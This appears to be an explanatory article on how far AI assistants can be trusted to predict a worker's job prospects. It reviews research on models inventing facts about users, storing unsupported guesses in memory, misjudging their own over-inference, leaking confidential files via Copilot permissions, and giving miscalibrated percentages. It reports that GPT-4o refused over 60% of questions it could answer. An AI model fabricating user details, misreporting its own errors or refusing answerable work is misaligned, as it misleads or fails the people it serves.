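*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) measured how far models go beyond what a user has told them. Its test, MirageBench, uses 150 invented people. Each has a profile of 15 attributes, such as occupation, hobbies and living situation, but the model sees only three facts. For Alex Chen, a software engineer, the facts are a job at a Seattle startup, a weekend of rock climbing and a cat that knocked over a coffee.

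Twelve models did six personal tasks for each person. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, then sorted every claim about the user into four classes. Suppose Dana had told an assistant that she coordinates a training program, spent the weekend on a grant application and has had no reply from her boss all week. Claims about her might fall into the classes like this:

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
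| Grounded | Restates what the user said | "You coordinate a training program" |
| Reasonable | Goes one common-sense step further | "Your program relies on outside money" |
| Stereotype | Relies on a group the user belongs to | "As a trainer, you're outgoing" |
| Fabricated | Has no basis in what the user said | "Your boss would rather pay for automation" |

Over-inference covers the last two classes. Across 143,616 claims, it made up from 35% of claims by Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49% of those by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with GPT-5.5 at 38.5%. Fabrications were about three times as common as stereotypes. A human annotator labelled 400 of the claims without seeing Opus's labels, and the two agreed 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inference.

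The rate depended on how much of the answer the three facts could supply:

| Task | Grounded | Reasonable | Over-inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a $100 birthday gift | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Write a dating profile | 34% | 38% | 28% |
| Plan a weekend in a new city | 26% | 35% | 39% |
| Say what stresses the user most | 22% | 38% | 40% |
| Write a letter of recommendation | 12% | 40% | 48% |
| Describe the user's home | 15% | 27% | 58% |

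A person's hobby is enough to suggest a gift, but their job and cat reveal very little about their living room, so models describing homes often relied on stereotypes, such as a modern, functional apartment for a software engineer. The letters of recommendation contained few stereotypes but the most fabrications, at 40% of claims. Such letters normally cite achievements, so the models credited people with leadership or with mentoring junior colleagues, although the three facts included nothing of the kind. Explanations of why a program will close usually mention a budget or a change of strategy, and this convention works much like the required fields in Usman's forms.

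These rates are probably higher than Dana would see in an ordinary chat. The instructions told the models to be specific and personalized, and a model can only guess when asked to describe a home it has never seen. The scoring is also strict. If a user asks for a weekend itinerary, saying that the user is planning a trip counts as fabrication, because none of the three facts mentions a trip. No task asked about the future of a job. The question about stress is probably the closest, since the answer depends on circumstances the user hasn't described.

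### Asking the assistant to list its evidence

The same models made far fewer errors when the researchers asked them what they could infer about a person. Each model listed its claims, marked each one as stated or inferred, and explained its reasoning. Opus judged 0.7% to 4.6% of these claims incorrect.

The comparison with over-inference isn't exact. An unsupported claim can turn out to be correct, so counting incorrect claims gives a lower figure than counting unsupported ones. A model making a list can also leave out anything doubtful, whereas a letter of recommendation needs achievements from somewhere. But the average gap was almost 39 percentage points, which makes the method worth trying. Before asking about June, Dana could write:

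> List what you know about my job from earlier chats. For each item, say whether I told you or you inferred it, and what you inferred it from.

She could also ask the assistant to check its reply. Sun and colleagues had each model sort the claims in its own replies into the same four classes. Most models tended to report more over-inference in the replies where Opus also found more. The AUROC for picking out the worse replies ranged from 0.58 to 0.83. So if an assistant marks several of its claims about Dana as guesses, she should take the warning seriously.

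However, a low self-reported rate is a poor reason to choose one model over another. Qwen3-8B classed 13% of its own claims as over-inference, while Opus classed 49% of them that way. For Kimi K2.5, the self-reported rate was 58% and Opus's was 43%. Across the 12 models, those that reported less over-inference tended to have more of it, with a rank correlation of −0.60. The researchers call this result exploratory. They had only 12 models, several from the same developers, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so there may be no relationship.

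### How guesses build up in memory

A guess does limited harm if the assistant discards it after one reply, but memory can preserve it. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) uses "memory" for facts that a system saves from what the user typed, and "inference" for conclusions the user never stated. In the paper's example, a woman asks for help with an email requesting sick leave. A model can plausibly infer something about her role, her general health and how she gets on with her manager, though she has mentioned none of these.

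In a small pilot, Sun and colleagues had models keep notes on two invented people over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's notes contained an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round and 125 after the eighth. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 15.5 to 104.5. GPT-5.4-nano stayed at about 15 because it replaced most of its notes every round.

The pilot is weak evidence of how fast memory grows in real products because it covered only two people, the counts include sound inferences, and the models were instructed to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. More worryingly, the researchers found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because of a contradiction, although the instructions allowed it. GPT-5.5 recorded an "urban professional lifestyle" for one person and kept the entry after that person described visiting a big city for fun for the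 first time.

Models have more opportunities for error in real conversations than in synthetic ones. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, used Llama 3.3, an older open model, to extract lasting facts about users from both kinds of conversation. Three annotators judged whether the conversations supported those facts. The share of facts with problems was 22 percentage points higher for real conversations than for synthetic ones. The annotators often disagreed, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the types of error are easy to recognise.

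GPT-5.4 sorted the 1,225 doubtful cases by cause. In just over half, the model had generalised too far, for instance by recording that someone was learning French after a single translation request. In another 16%, it had mistaken the content of a task for a fact about the user. One user asked for a fictional cover letter, and the model recorded that the user had five years of marketing experience.

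Something similar could easily happen to Dana. Suppose she used the assistant in October to help a friend with a cover letter, and it stored "User is looking for a new job." When she asks about layoffs in December, the assistant may treat that note as a sign that her position is shaky. The reply would look grounded because it draws on a stored note, but the note was only the assistant's guess.

Zhang and colleagues found that many of these errors were easy to correct. They trained a small classifier on the annotators' judgments and used it to send unsupported facts back to the extracting model for revision. In a trial with 250 facts, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90%. Dana can correct such errors by hand, since the main assistants let users read and delete stored memories. She should look especially for entries about her employer, her manager or her plans that she doesn't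 remember stating.

People may not be inclined to look for errors. Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences from their own chat histories. The users were more often curious than upset, and felt uncomfortable mainly when an inference misrepresented them or seemed intrusive. A false entry about a user's employer might cause no discomfort, because the user has no way of knowing it is false.

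Stored details can even affect answers that should be the same for everyone. *When Personalization Misleads*, by Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), describes models that answer a factual question correctly without the user's history but incorrectly with it. In a simulation where small models played learners and larger ones played teachers, the learners' answers were 10.5% less accurate on average when the teacher had a user's history. All the models were fairly small, and no people took part. Still, if Dana wants to know when the law requires notice of a layoff, she loses nothing by asking with memory switched off.

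### Correct inferences from real clues

Models can also infer personal details correctly when the text contains enough clues. Staab and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave models the public comments of Reddit users and asked them to guess details such as the users' income and where they lived. They told the models to act as an expert investigator and give their three best guesses for each detail. According to *SPARC* (2026), the test covered eight attributes and 520 real profiles, and showed that models could infer personal information without having memorised the text.

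*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) reports that a later system, using GPT-4, inferred an average of 86 different attributes per user from Reddit users' comments. The system gave each inference a confidence score. Accuracy, as judged by people, rose from 85% at the lowest score to 100% for scores above 3.

These results are consistent with MirageBench. Its models had three facts and had to write about things those facts didn't cover, while the Reddit models had a body of comments and looked for details that people tend to give away as they write, such as a tram line they complain about, which narrows down where they live.

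Dana's chat history might similarly reveal her city, her profession and roughly what she earns, but not what management decided in November. Correctly guessing where she lives doesn't show that an assistant can predict whether her program will close.

Researchers can also word such a test to discourage baseless guesses. *GraphProfiler* (2026) instructs the model to answer "Unknown" if the texts don't support an inference. The model may not guess from stereotypes, but it may use indirect clues that are concrete and clearly about the user, and it must give the clues behind each answer. Dana could apply the same standard to a claim about her job. She would accept "Your boss cancelled three planning meetings" if she had mentioned the cancellations, but reject "companies like yours tend to cut training first."

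### What a connected assistant can reach

Access to company files affects an assistant's predictions more than memory does. An assistant that can open management's list can tell the two Danas apart, even though their chats are identical.

When Dana types a question into Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, Copilot searches for relevant emails, chats and documents through a service called Microsoft Graph. It adds what it finds to her question and sends both to a language model, which writes the reply. Developers call this method retrieval-augmented generation. The model receives the files only when someone asks a question, and Microsoft says it doesn't use the files or users' questions to train the underlying models. So a colleague who opens the draft budget through Copilot should not be adding it to a future model's training data.

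Copilot follows the permissions the company has already set. According to Microsoft, it doesn't access anything the user isn't authorised to see. So Dana's Copilot can find management's list only if Dana herself could have opened the file.

In many companies, employees can open far more files than anyone intended. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026, *Fortune*) lists the usual causes: sites shared with the whole company, public links, and group access that nobody has reviewed in years. An HR manager might save a staffing plan to a project site without realising that all 400 employees have access to it. Dana could have opened the plan for months, but she would have had to know where to look.

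Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John that companies had relied on this kind of friction to deter curious staff. An assistant removes most of it, since Dana can come across the plan by asking an innocent question about her own goals for the spring. If she asks about layoffs directly, her employer may be able to see the question.

Employers can prevent this by limiting access before they switch the assistant on. Microsoft recommends "just enough access", which lets people see little beyond what their work requires. Many employers apparently haven't got that far. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey of security leaders in which two-thirds said their organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot for fear of exposing confidential data. CoreView, which ran the survey, has an interest in the result because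 it sells software for managing Microsoft 365. The survey also measures how worried security leaders are, not how often employees find something they shouldn't.

Safeguards that companies add on top of permissions can also fail. A company can label an email confidential and set a policy that stops Copilot from processing it, but in early 2026 a coding error let Copilot Chat summarise such emails if they were in the user's Sent Items or Drafts folder. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) dates the first customer reports to 21 January and Microsoft's advisory to 3 February. Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*.

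The error affected only users' own folders, so it wouldn't have shown Dana an email between two directors. But it could have given one of those directors a summary of a confidential draft that the policy should have kept away from Copilot.

### The story about Brenda

John's article begins with an employee named Brenda, who asks Copilot for help with her first-quarter goals. Copilot finds a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and advises her to plan around losing her job in February.

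The story about Brenda is fictional. It comes from a comedy sketch that Kyler Cheatham, co-founder of a technology advisory firm, posted on TikTok on 1 December 2026. A viewer without that context could easily mistake the clip for a report of a real leak.

John presents the risk behind the joke as real. Bargury says Zenity has seen many cases of AI agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had it. He doesn't mention layoffs, though, and Zenity sells products that control such agents. The permission problem makes Brenda's story plausible, but the story is not evidence that Copilot has ever told someone about their own layoff.

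### How a real file can lead to a wrong answer

Suppose Dana's Copilot does find a restructuring plan and replies that her program will close in April. If the plan contains that date, the claim isn't fabricated, but it may still turn out to be wrong.

The plan may be only a proposal. Imagine that 70% of the closures in drafts like this one go ahead, and that the company lays off half the staff of a closed program and moves the rest. Dana's chance of losing her job through the closure is then:

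0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35

That is about six times the 6% base rate, so the file matters a great deal. But the file contains only a proposal about a program, and a reply that treats her layoff as already decided would be wrong about two times in three.

The plan may also be out of date. Companies keep old versions and seldom mark them as outdated. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a test that recreates this problem with company documents between six months and three years old. Each contains a figure that would have been right at the time, and none has a label such as "archived" or "outdated".

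*MMEnterprise-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how well current models handle changing records, using 30 simulated workplace projects with 7,140 messages, emails, notes, slides and other records. When the simulated colleagues corrected a figure, the old one stayed in the files. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 53% of the 1,613 questions correctly when given the ten records that a search ranked highest, and 68% when given 50. On questions about conflicting or revised information, it got about a third right with ten records and just over half with 50.

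Some of these errors occurred because the search often missed evidence the model needed. With ten records, the search returned only 41% of the relevant evidence. But GPT-5.6 Sol also made mistakes when it had the right material. In one project, colleagues moved a deadline from 1 September to 2 September. The model gave the current deadline correctly, but gave the same date when asked for the previous one. In another, a revised memo corrected an interview count to 34 and added a new row with a value of 23. When asked for the value in the new row, the model answered 34.

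A mistake like the second one could be serious for Dana. A restructuring plan may list a dozen programs with a date beside each, and an assistant that takes the date from the wrong row would give a wrong answer that cites a real file.

The assistant could also mix up people or programs, for example if the company has two training programs or a second Dana in another office. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) notes that company records refer to the same person by full name, username or job title. It leaves questions about individual employees for future work, so its results don't show how often assistants mix people up.

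Their test does show how easily a search can miss a file. They simulated a technology company with about 500,000 documents, including misfiled ones and near-copies with altered facts, and had GPT-5.4 answer questions about them using three different search methods. GPT-5.4 was right 50% to 79% of the time when the question shared some wording with the document that held the answer, but only 33% to 45% of the time when the wording was different. Dana would ask whether the company is cutting her training program, but the file might refer to "L&D consolidation" or use a project codename. So if Copilot finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that her job is safe.

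### When the files don't contain the answer

The files will often contain information about Dana's program that doesn't settle her question. A budget might show that the training department will go from eight posts to five, but not which three will be cut. The honest reply is that the file doesn't show whether her post is one of them. An assistant may guess instead, for instance by reasoning that coordinators are easier to replace than trainers.

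Test results differ on how well models resist this. In EnterpriseRAG-Bench, GPT-5.4 recognised that the information was missing in all 20 questions of this kind with each of three search methods. This is encouraging, though the sample is small. Lee and colleagues tested models on 87 unanswerable questions and found lower scores. With ten records, GPT-5.6 Sol recognised 66% of the questions as unanswerable and Gemini 3.8 Flash 87%. With 50 records, GPT-5.6 Sol improved to 72%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash fell to 75%.

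How the researchers wrote their questions may explain part of the difference. Lee and colleagues created some of theirs by changing one detail of an answerable question, so the records contained plenty of material that almost answered them. Dana's case is closer to this, because her company's files probably mention her program hundreds of times, in invoices, schedules and meeting notes, without recording a decision about its future.

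Access to search can make a model less likely to decline a question it can't answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine older models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Search raised accuracy on the answerable half from 56% to 69%. On the unanswerable half, the average rate at which models declined to answer fell from about 54% to 48%. One small model, Hermes 3, accounted for much of that fall. Without it, the average fell only from about 53% to 50%, so the harm was slight for most of the models.

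The type of document the search returned made a much bigger difference. The models abstained on less than 20% of the unanswerable questions when every document in the results seemed to support an answer, and on about 90% or more when every document indicated that the question had no answer. But documents of the second type made up only 13% to 22% of the search results.

Statements that a decision hasn't been made are probably rare in company files too. Managers write down plans and options, but few write a memo to say they haven't yet decided about the training program. So an assistant searching for an answer to Dana's question will find documents that support one outcome or the other much more easily than evidence that it should wait.

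The earlier part of a conversation may also matter. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini was less likely to abstain on an unanswerable question after a series of answerable ones. If Dana has spent the morning asking Copilot for meeting times and budget codes, she might do better to ask about her job in a new chat. Telling six models with search that abstaining was acceptable raised their abstention rate from 50% to 60% and lowered their accuracy on answerable questions by less than two points.

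Some models have the opposite fault. For *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) took questions that models could answer from the documents supplied, then introduced flaws such as contradictions and missing facts. In one kind of flaw, which closely resembles the budget with eight posts, the question asks for one level of detail, such as a city's average income, but the documents contain another, such as two people's salaries.

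The best of more than 30 models, Claude Sonnet 4, declined for the right reason in 73% of the cases with a single flawed document. With several documents, the best score was 47%. These models are now old, and the scoring was demanding because a model had to identify the flaw as well as decline. GPT-4o failed to decline in only about 4% of the cases where it should have. But it also declined more than 60% of the questions it could have answered, so Dana could learn very little about what was in the files from a refusal by a model like that.

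### Opening the cited file

A big advantage of a connected assistant over an ordinary chat is that Dana can check its source. She needs to read the file itself, because a citation doesn't guarantee that the file supports the claim. *EvidenT* (2026) describes a month-long pilot of a company assistant that cited sources for its answers. Some of the assistant's claims didn't match the cited sources, and some citations were hard to verify.

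| What to read | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The date and version | Whether a newer version exists that may have dropped the closure |
| The author | Whether the plan comes from someone who can make the decision, or from an analyst who was asked for options |
| The status | Whether anyone has approved the plan, or it is still a draft or a paper for discussion |
| The exact line | Whether the April date belongs to her program, and whether the file mentions her post at all |

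A file not marked "draft" may still be a draft, and a name that includes both "final" and "V3" is weak evidence that the file is the final version. If a file's status is unclear, Dana can look for a later record that depends on the decision, such as an approved budget or a renewed room booking for the autumn course.

Copilot is supposed to retrieve only what she has permission to view, so she should be able to open any file it cites. If it cites no file, or the file doesn't give the April date, she has no more reason to believe that date than if it had come from an assistant without access to company files.

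## What a percentage from the assistant is worth

Dana can't check a percentage the way she can open and read a file that Copilot cites. If an assistant tells her she has a 70% chance of losing her job by June, the number looks like the result of a calculation. It may be one, if the assistant started from a base rate and adjusted it for the clues she gave. But a model can also write "70%" because it fits the sentence, without calculating anything.

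### How a model comes to write "70%"

Researchers who can see the probabilities a model gives to possible next words can turn them into a forecast. They might give the model Dana's question with two choices, A for "yes" and B for "no". If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.56 and "B" 0.24, with the rest spread over other text, its forecast of a layoff is:

0.56 / (0.56 + 0.24) = 0.70

Dana's chat doesn't show her these probabilities. When she asks for a percentage, the model generates the digits the same way it generates any other text, so a model that assigns 95% probability to "yes" may still write "70%".

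*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns from its training text how people express confidence, but not how often confident people are right. Many people write that they are 90% sure their boss wants them out, but few later report what happened.

The percentage an assistant gives may not be arbitrary. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reviews evidence that a model works out its confidence while writing an answer and retrieves it when asked. But another study it reviews found that the internal signal for stated confidence was separate from the signal for whether the answer was right. Small chat models (3 to 9 billion parameters) reported close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong.

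### Scoring a forecast

Researchers often grade such percentages with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of people, pᵢ is the forecast for person i, and yᵢ is 1 if that person lost their job and 0 if they didn't. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

Take 1,000 employees, 60 of whom lose their jobs within six months, in line with the 6% base rate. A forecaster who says 6% to everyone is off by 0.94 for those 60 people and by 0.06 for the other 940:

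0.06 × 0.94² + 0.94 × 0.06² ≈ 0.056

A forecaster who says 90% to everyone does far worse:

0.06 × 0.10² + 0.94 × 0.90² ≈ 0.76

| Forecast | Brier score | Calibrated? | Tells people apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for everyone | 0.762 | No | No |
| 50% for everyone | 0.250 | No | No |
| 6% for everyone | 0.056 | Yes | No |
| 42% for 100 people, 2% for the other 900, both correct on average | 0.042 | Yes | Partly |
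| 100% for the 60 who lose their jobs, 0% for the rest | 0 | Yes | Completely |

The forecaster who says 6% to everyone is perfectly calibrated, because 6% of them did lose their jobs, but the coordinator whose grant is about to expire heard the same number as the payroll manager. The forecaster who says 42% to some people and 2% to others is equally well calibrated and much more useful. So even if a developer could show that its assistant was well calibrated on layoffs, Dana wouldn't know whether her percentage reflected anything about her.

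The 42% forecaster also predicts better than anyone has using background facts. The best layoff forecasts in the Fragile Families Challenge had an R² of about 0.05, which would lower the Brier score in this example only from 0.056 to 0.054.

The 50% row matters because people often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean they have no idea. A 50% forecast of a layoff is a strong claim, about eight times the base rate.

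A single outcome can make the worst forecaster look like the best. If Dana loses her job, the 90% forecast scores 0.01 on her case and the 6% forecast scores 0.88, where lower is better. She would probably remember who said 90%, and might never hear about the 940 people who got the same warning and kept their jobs.

### What models do with facts about a person

In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) tested 17 language models on individual records from a large US Census survey. In the main task, a model read ten facts about a person, such as age and place of birth, and estimated the chance that the person earned more than $50,000 a year. People with the same ten facts can have different incomes, so a good forecaster should often be unsure.

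The researchers got forecasts from each model in two ways. They read its probabilities for two lettered answers, as in the calculation above, and separately asked it to write a number between 0 and 1. To measure calibration, they sorted the forecasts into ten bands and averaged the gap between the forecasts and the share of people who actually earned that much.

| Model after post-training | Average gap, lettered answers | Average gap, written number |
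|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 24 points | 5 points |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 21 points | 11 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 27 points | 25 points |
| Yi 34B | 19 points | 22 points |

On multiple-choice questions, models that had only been pretrained were generally underconfident, with forecasts clustered around 50%. Post-training pushed the forecasts towards 0% and 100%. Llama 3 70B, for example, went from 7 points underconfident to 22 points overconfident, without getting better at ranking people by income. Even when one post-trained model was given only a person's race and place of birth, its forecasts were spread much more widely than the pretrained version's.

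In the post-trained models, written numbers were usually better calibrated but slightly worse at ranking people. The better calibration helps Dana, because she gets a written number. At least one model was well calibrated on each of the study's five tasks, but it wasn't the same model each time, so a model's good result on income is a poor reason to trust it on layoffs.

These models are now old, and income is easier to predict than a layoff. Another task, predicting whether a person had changed address, is more like Dana's question because it concerns an event. On that task, the language models were consistently worse at ranking people than a simple statistical model trained on the survey data.

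*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) extended the work to 31 datasets with GPT-4o mini and a small Llama model. The forecasts for a given dataset were often consistently too high or consistently too low, although the models could still rank cases well. If the same is true of layoffs, an assistant that gives Dana 30% and a colleague 10% may be right that Dana's job is less secure but wrong about both numbers. An employer with years of records could measure and correct the error, but Dana doesn't have those records.

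### Newer models and questions nobody could answer

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 more recent models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state the chance that each answer was right. With four options, a model that guesses at random and says "25%" each time would get a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367 even though it was one of the newest.

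(The 6% forecaster's 0.056 looks better than any of these, but only because layoffs are rare. Brier scores are comparable only on the same questions.)

The researchers meant fifty of the questions to be answerable only by someone who had been there, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on 1 April 2026. The stronger models tended to put their confidence in these answers at 25%, which is the right figure for a guess. They were correct well over a quarter of the time, so some of the questions may have been easier to guess than intended.

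This is the most encouraging result for a private workplace fact, but the instructions helped the models by telling them that 25 means a random guess among four options. Dana's question gives no such baseline. Guessing between "yes" and "no" would suggest 50%, so the assistant has to supply the right starting point, about 6%, itself.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that post-training made models' stated confidence worse. This seems to conflict with the census study, in which post-training improved written numbers. The results may differ because the later study asked how sure a model was of an answer, while the census study asked how likely something was to be true of a person. The later study also compared a model's confidence in an answer presented as its own with its confidence in the same answer presented in the user's message, and concluded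 that models are overconfident in their own answers. Dana should therefore ask for the percentage before the assistant makes a prediction. If it has already predicted a layoff, she can paste the prediction into a new chat, without saying where it came from, and ask how likely it is.

### Predicting a person from a profile

Some studies suggest that models can predict individuals quite well if they know enough about them. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes one in which models read interviews with people, then answered survey questions as those people. People don't always give the same answers twice, so the researchers divided each model's accuracy by how consistently the person repeated their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeats 80% of their answers and the model gets 69% right, its adjusted score is about 0.86.

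On a general survey of social attitudes, the models scored 0.83 when given an interview and 0.86 when given an interview and survey answers, compared with 0.74 when given only basic facts such as age. On economic games, where people make choices about money, the score was 0.66. So an interview seems to add information about the individual, at least for attitudes.

The digital twin study by Peng and colleagues found almost no such gain from more than 500 survey answers. Another version of the study, *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), adds that the models' answers varied less from person to person than real people's did. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* warns that a low average error doesn't show that a model is predicting individuals. The forecaster who says 6% to everyone, for example, can have a low average error without distinguishing one person from another.

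A perfect imitation of Dana could predict how she would answer a survey about job security, but it would be of limited use here because management decides whether she keeps the job.

### AI systems that forecast as well as professionals

The strongest evidence for trusting the assistant's percentages comes from forecasting contests. Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by an average of 20 points per question.

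The score compares the probabilities the two teams gave the actual outcome. If the professionals gave that outcome 60%, a score gap of 20 points means the bots gave it about 49%, and a gap of 0.26 points means they gave it 59.8%. Individual professionals still have an edge, as four of the ten finished above every individual bot.

Bots have also done well against a wider field. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that they held five of the top ten places, including first, in the summer Metaculus Cup on 20 August. De Neufville, who works with a company that makes one of these systems, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. In September an AI won the cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). In July the Forecasting Research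 Institute concluded that AI models had likely matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on the ForecastBench test (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, disagrees in its reply, *Not So Fast*. It says that language models haven't matched its forecasters in work for clients, though the sample is small. It also cites the large lead Metaculus's professional forecasters had over models, but that lead had nearly disappeared by spring 2026. Its more interesting objection is that good forecasters resist overreacting to prominent news. In its example, superforecasters barely changed their forecast of a US central bank decision because the bank itself had given no signal, and they were right. An assistant that jumps to 60% after being told about a hiring freeze would be making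 the mistake they avoided.

There is now strong evidence, though, that AI can forecast public questions well. Most of the best results come from specialised systems, but Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind. Dana's assistant may well forecast elections better than anyone she knows.

It would still lack most of what makes those forecasts possible. One contest question in the spring asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. A bot could search for past deliveries, analysts' estimates and recent news, but a search about Dana's program might find only the company's own page about it. The contest question also had a deadline and a precise rule for settling it. "Will my program be cut?" has no deadline and no rule for whether a program that loses half its budget but keeps its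 name counts as cut.

The reliability of a percentage also depends on whether developers can check earlier predictions against what happened. Metaculus' *FutureEval* describes forecasting contests that repeat every four months, with a smaller one every two weeks, so developers soon learn whether their bots' percentages are too high or too low. Nobody tells an assistant's developer whether a user who asked about their job still had it months later.

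She can supply some of the missing parts. "Will I still be on the payroll on 30 June?" is a question that somebody could score. And part of her problem may be public, for instance if her funder is a government agency whose budget is before the legislature. Suppose the assistant puts the chance of a cut to that agency's training grants at 30%. Dana thinks she would have a 50% chance of losing her job if the cut happened and a 3% chance if it didn't:

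0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.03 ≈ 0.17

The contest results give her a reason to take the 30% seriously. The 50% and the 3% depend on what her employer would do, so she should be wary of relying on the assistant for them. Alexander reports that in tests about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on "if this, then what" forecasts than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best people.

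### Asking ten times

Dana can test the assistant's percentage by asking the same question, in the same words, in ten new chats with memory switched off. If the answers run from 5% to 70%, nothing in her question constrains the number, and she shouldn't rely on any single answer. Small differences, such as 5% and 8%, are normal even for a sound estimate.

Agreement between repeated answers is harder to interpret. Ten answers of about 6% may mean that the assistant found the same published base rate each time, which is a good reason for them to agree. But ten answers of "April" could just reflect the model's tendency to write that month. If it writes "April" 90% of the time when someone asks about a program closing, the chance of getting it ten times in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

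Some models are consistently wrong. In ConfidenceBench, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.251, well behind the random guesser, and its score varied by only about 0.002 between runs. Each score averages 200 questions, which hides some of the variation in single answers. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) measured consistency and calibration separately when models put likelihoods into words, and found that most of the models it tested were poorly calibrated. GPT-5.4 was an exception, scoring 0.96 on calibration when describing how likely an event was, but no model scored above 0.40 when describing how uncertain that likelihood was.

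Averaging the ten answers would reduce the scatter. Metaculus's own bots similarly forecast each question five times and combine the results. But averaging can't remove an error that all the answers share. If the assistant's answers centre on 35% and the right figure is 6%, the average of ten thousand chats will still be about 35%. Adding weaker forecasters can make the combined forecast worse, as Wilson found when a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points per question.

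Dana can learn more by varying the question. She could ask five times mentioning the hiring freeze and five times leaving it out. If the number doesn't change, the assistant isn't using that information. If it rises from 6% to 60%, the assistant is probably giving the freeze too much weight. She could also ask in separate chats for the chance that she will lose her job by the end of June and the chance that she will still have it. The two answers should add up to about 100%. If they add up to 140%, at least one of them is wrong.

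## Why employees believe the prediction and what to do with it

Most people who ask an assistant about their job probably read one answer and judge whether it sounds right, rather than repeating the question ten times. That impression is a weak test, because a prediction can sound right for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

### Predictions that fit almost anyone

An assistant might tell Dana, "Your company is weighing competing priorities, and your role could look quite different by summer." This is true of nearly every employee, but Dana will probably take it as a comment on her own program. If she then gets a new manager or a smaller budget, the prediction will seem to have come true.

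The Barnum effect is the tendency to accept vague, general statements as accurate descriptions of oneself. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024) traces the research back to a 1949 study by the psychologist Bertram Forer. His participants rated generic personality statements as highly accurate when they believed the statements were about them specifically.

*Super-Intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people also accept generic predictions that seem to come from AI. In the study, 238 adults gave their birth details, took a short personality test and played a ten-round investment game with $10,000 of pretend money. Each then read three predictions about their future investing, supposedly from an AI model, astrology and a personality analysis.

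In fact, the researchers had prepared all the predictions in advance. Half the participants, chosen at random, read that they were rational investors who would earn above-average returns. The other half read that they were impulsive and would do worse. Participants rated each prediction from 1 to 7. The averages below, from Lee's thesis on the same experiment, combine the three sources.

| Quality rated | Favourable prediction | Unfavourable prediction |
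|---|---|---|
| Validity | 4.89 | 3.70 |
| Personal fit | 5.18 | 3.70 |
| Reliability | 4.07 | 3.32 |
| Usefulness | 4.34 | 3.61 |

Among the AI predictions alone, Lee estimates that favourable ones scored 36% higher than unfavourable ones for validity and 42% higher for personal fit. The unfavourable predictions averaged slightly below the middle of the scale, so people leaned towards rejecting them. This suggests that employees may believe false reassurance more readily than a false alarm. But the participants had no particular reason to expect bad returns, whereas Dana already suspects that her job is at risk. She may find a prediction that matches her fear more believable.

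People rated the AI predictions 0.66 points more valid than the astrological ones, and about as valid as those from the personality analysis. People who rated the astrological predictions higher also tended to rate the AI ones higher, by about 0.31 points for each extra point they gave astrology, after adjusting for other differences between participants. Lee and colleagues see this as a sign that trust in AI predictions is partly superstitious.

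That conclusion is plausible, but this correlation is weak evidence for it. After different opening lines, the three predictions made the same claims in nearly the same words, so people who consider themselves careful with money would tend to agree with all three. A separate questionnaire about paranormal beliefs, including horoscopes, is better evidence. Scores ran from 15 to 95, and people who scored 20 points higher rated the AI predictions about 0.4 points more valid. A more analytical thinking style made no clear difference.

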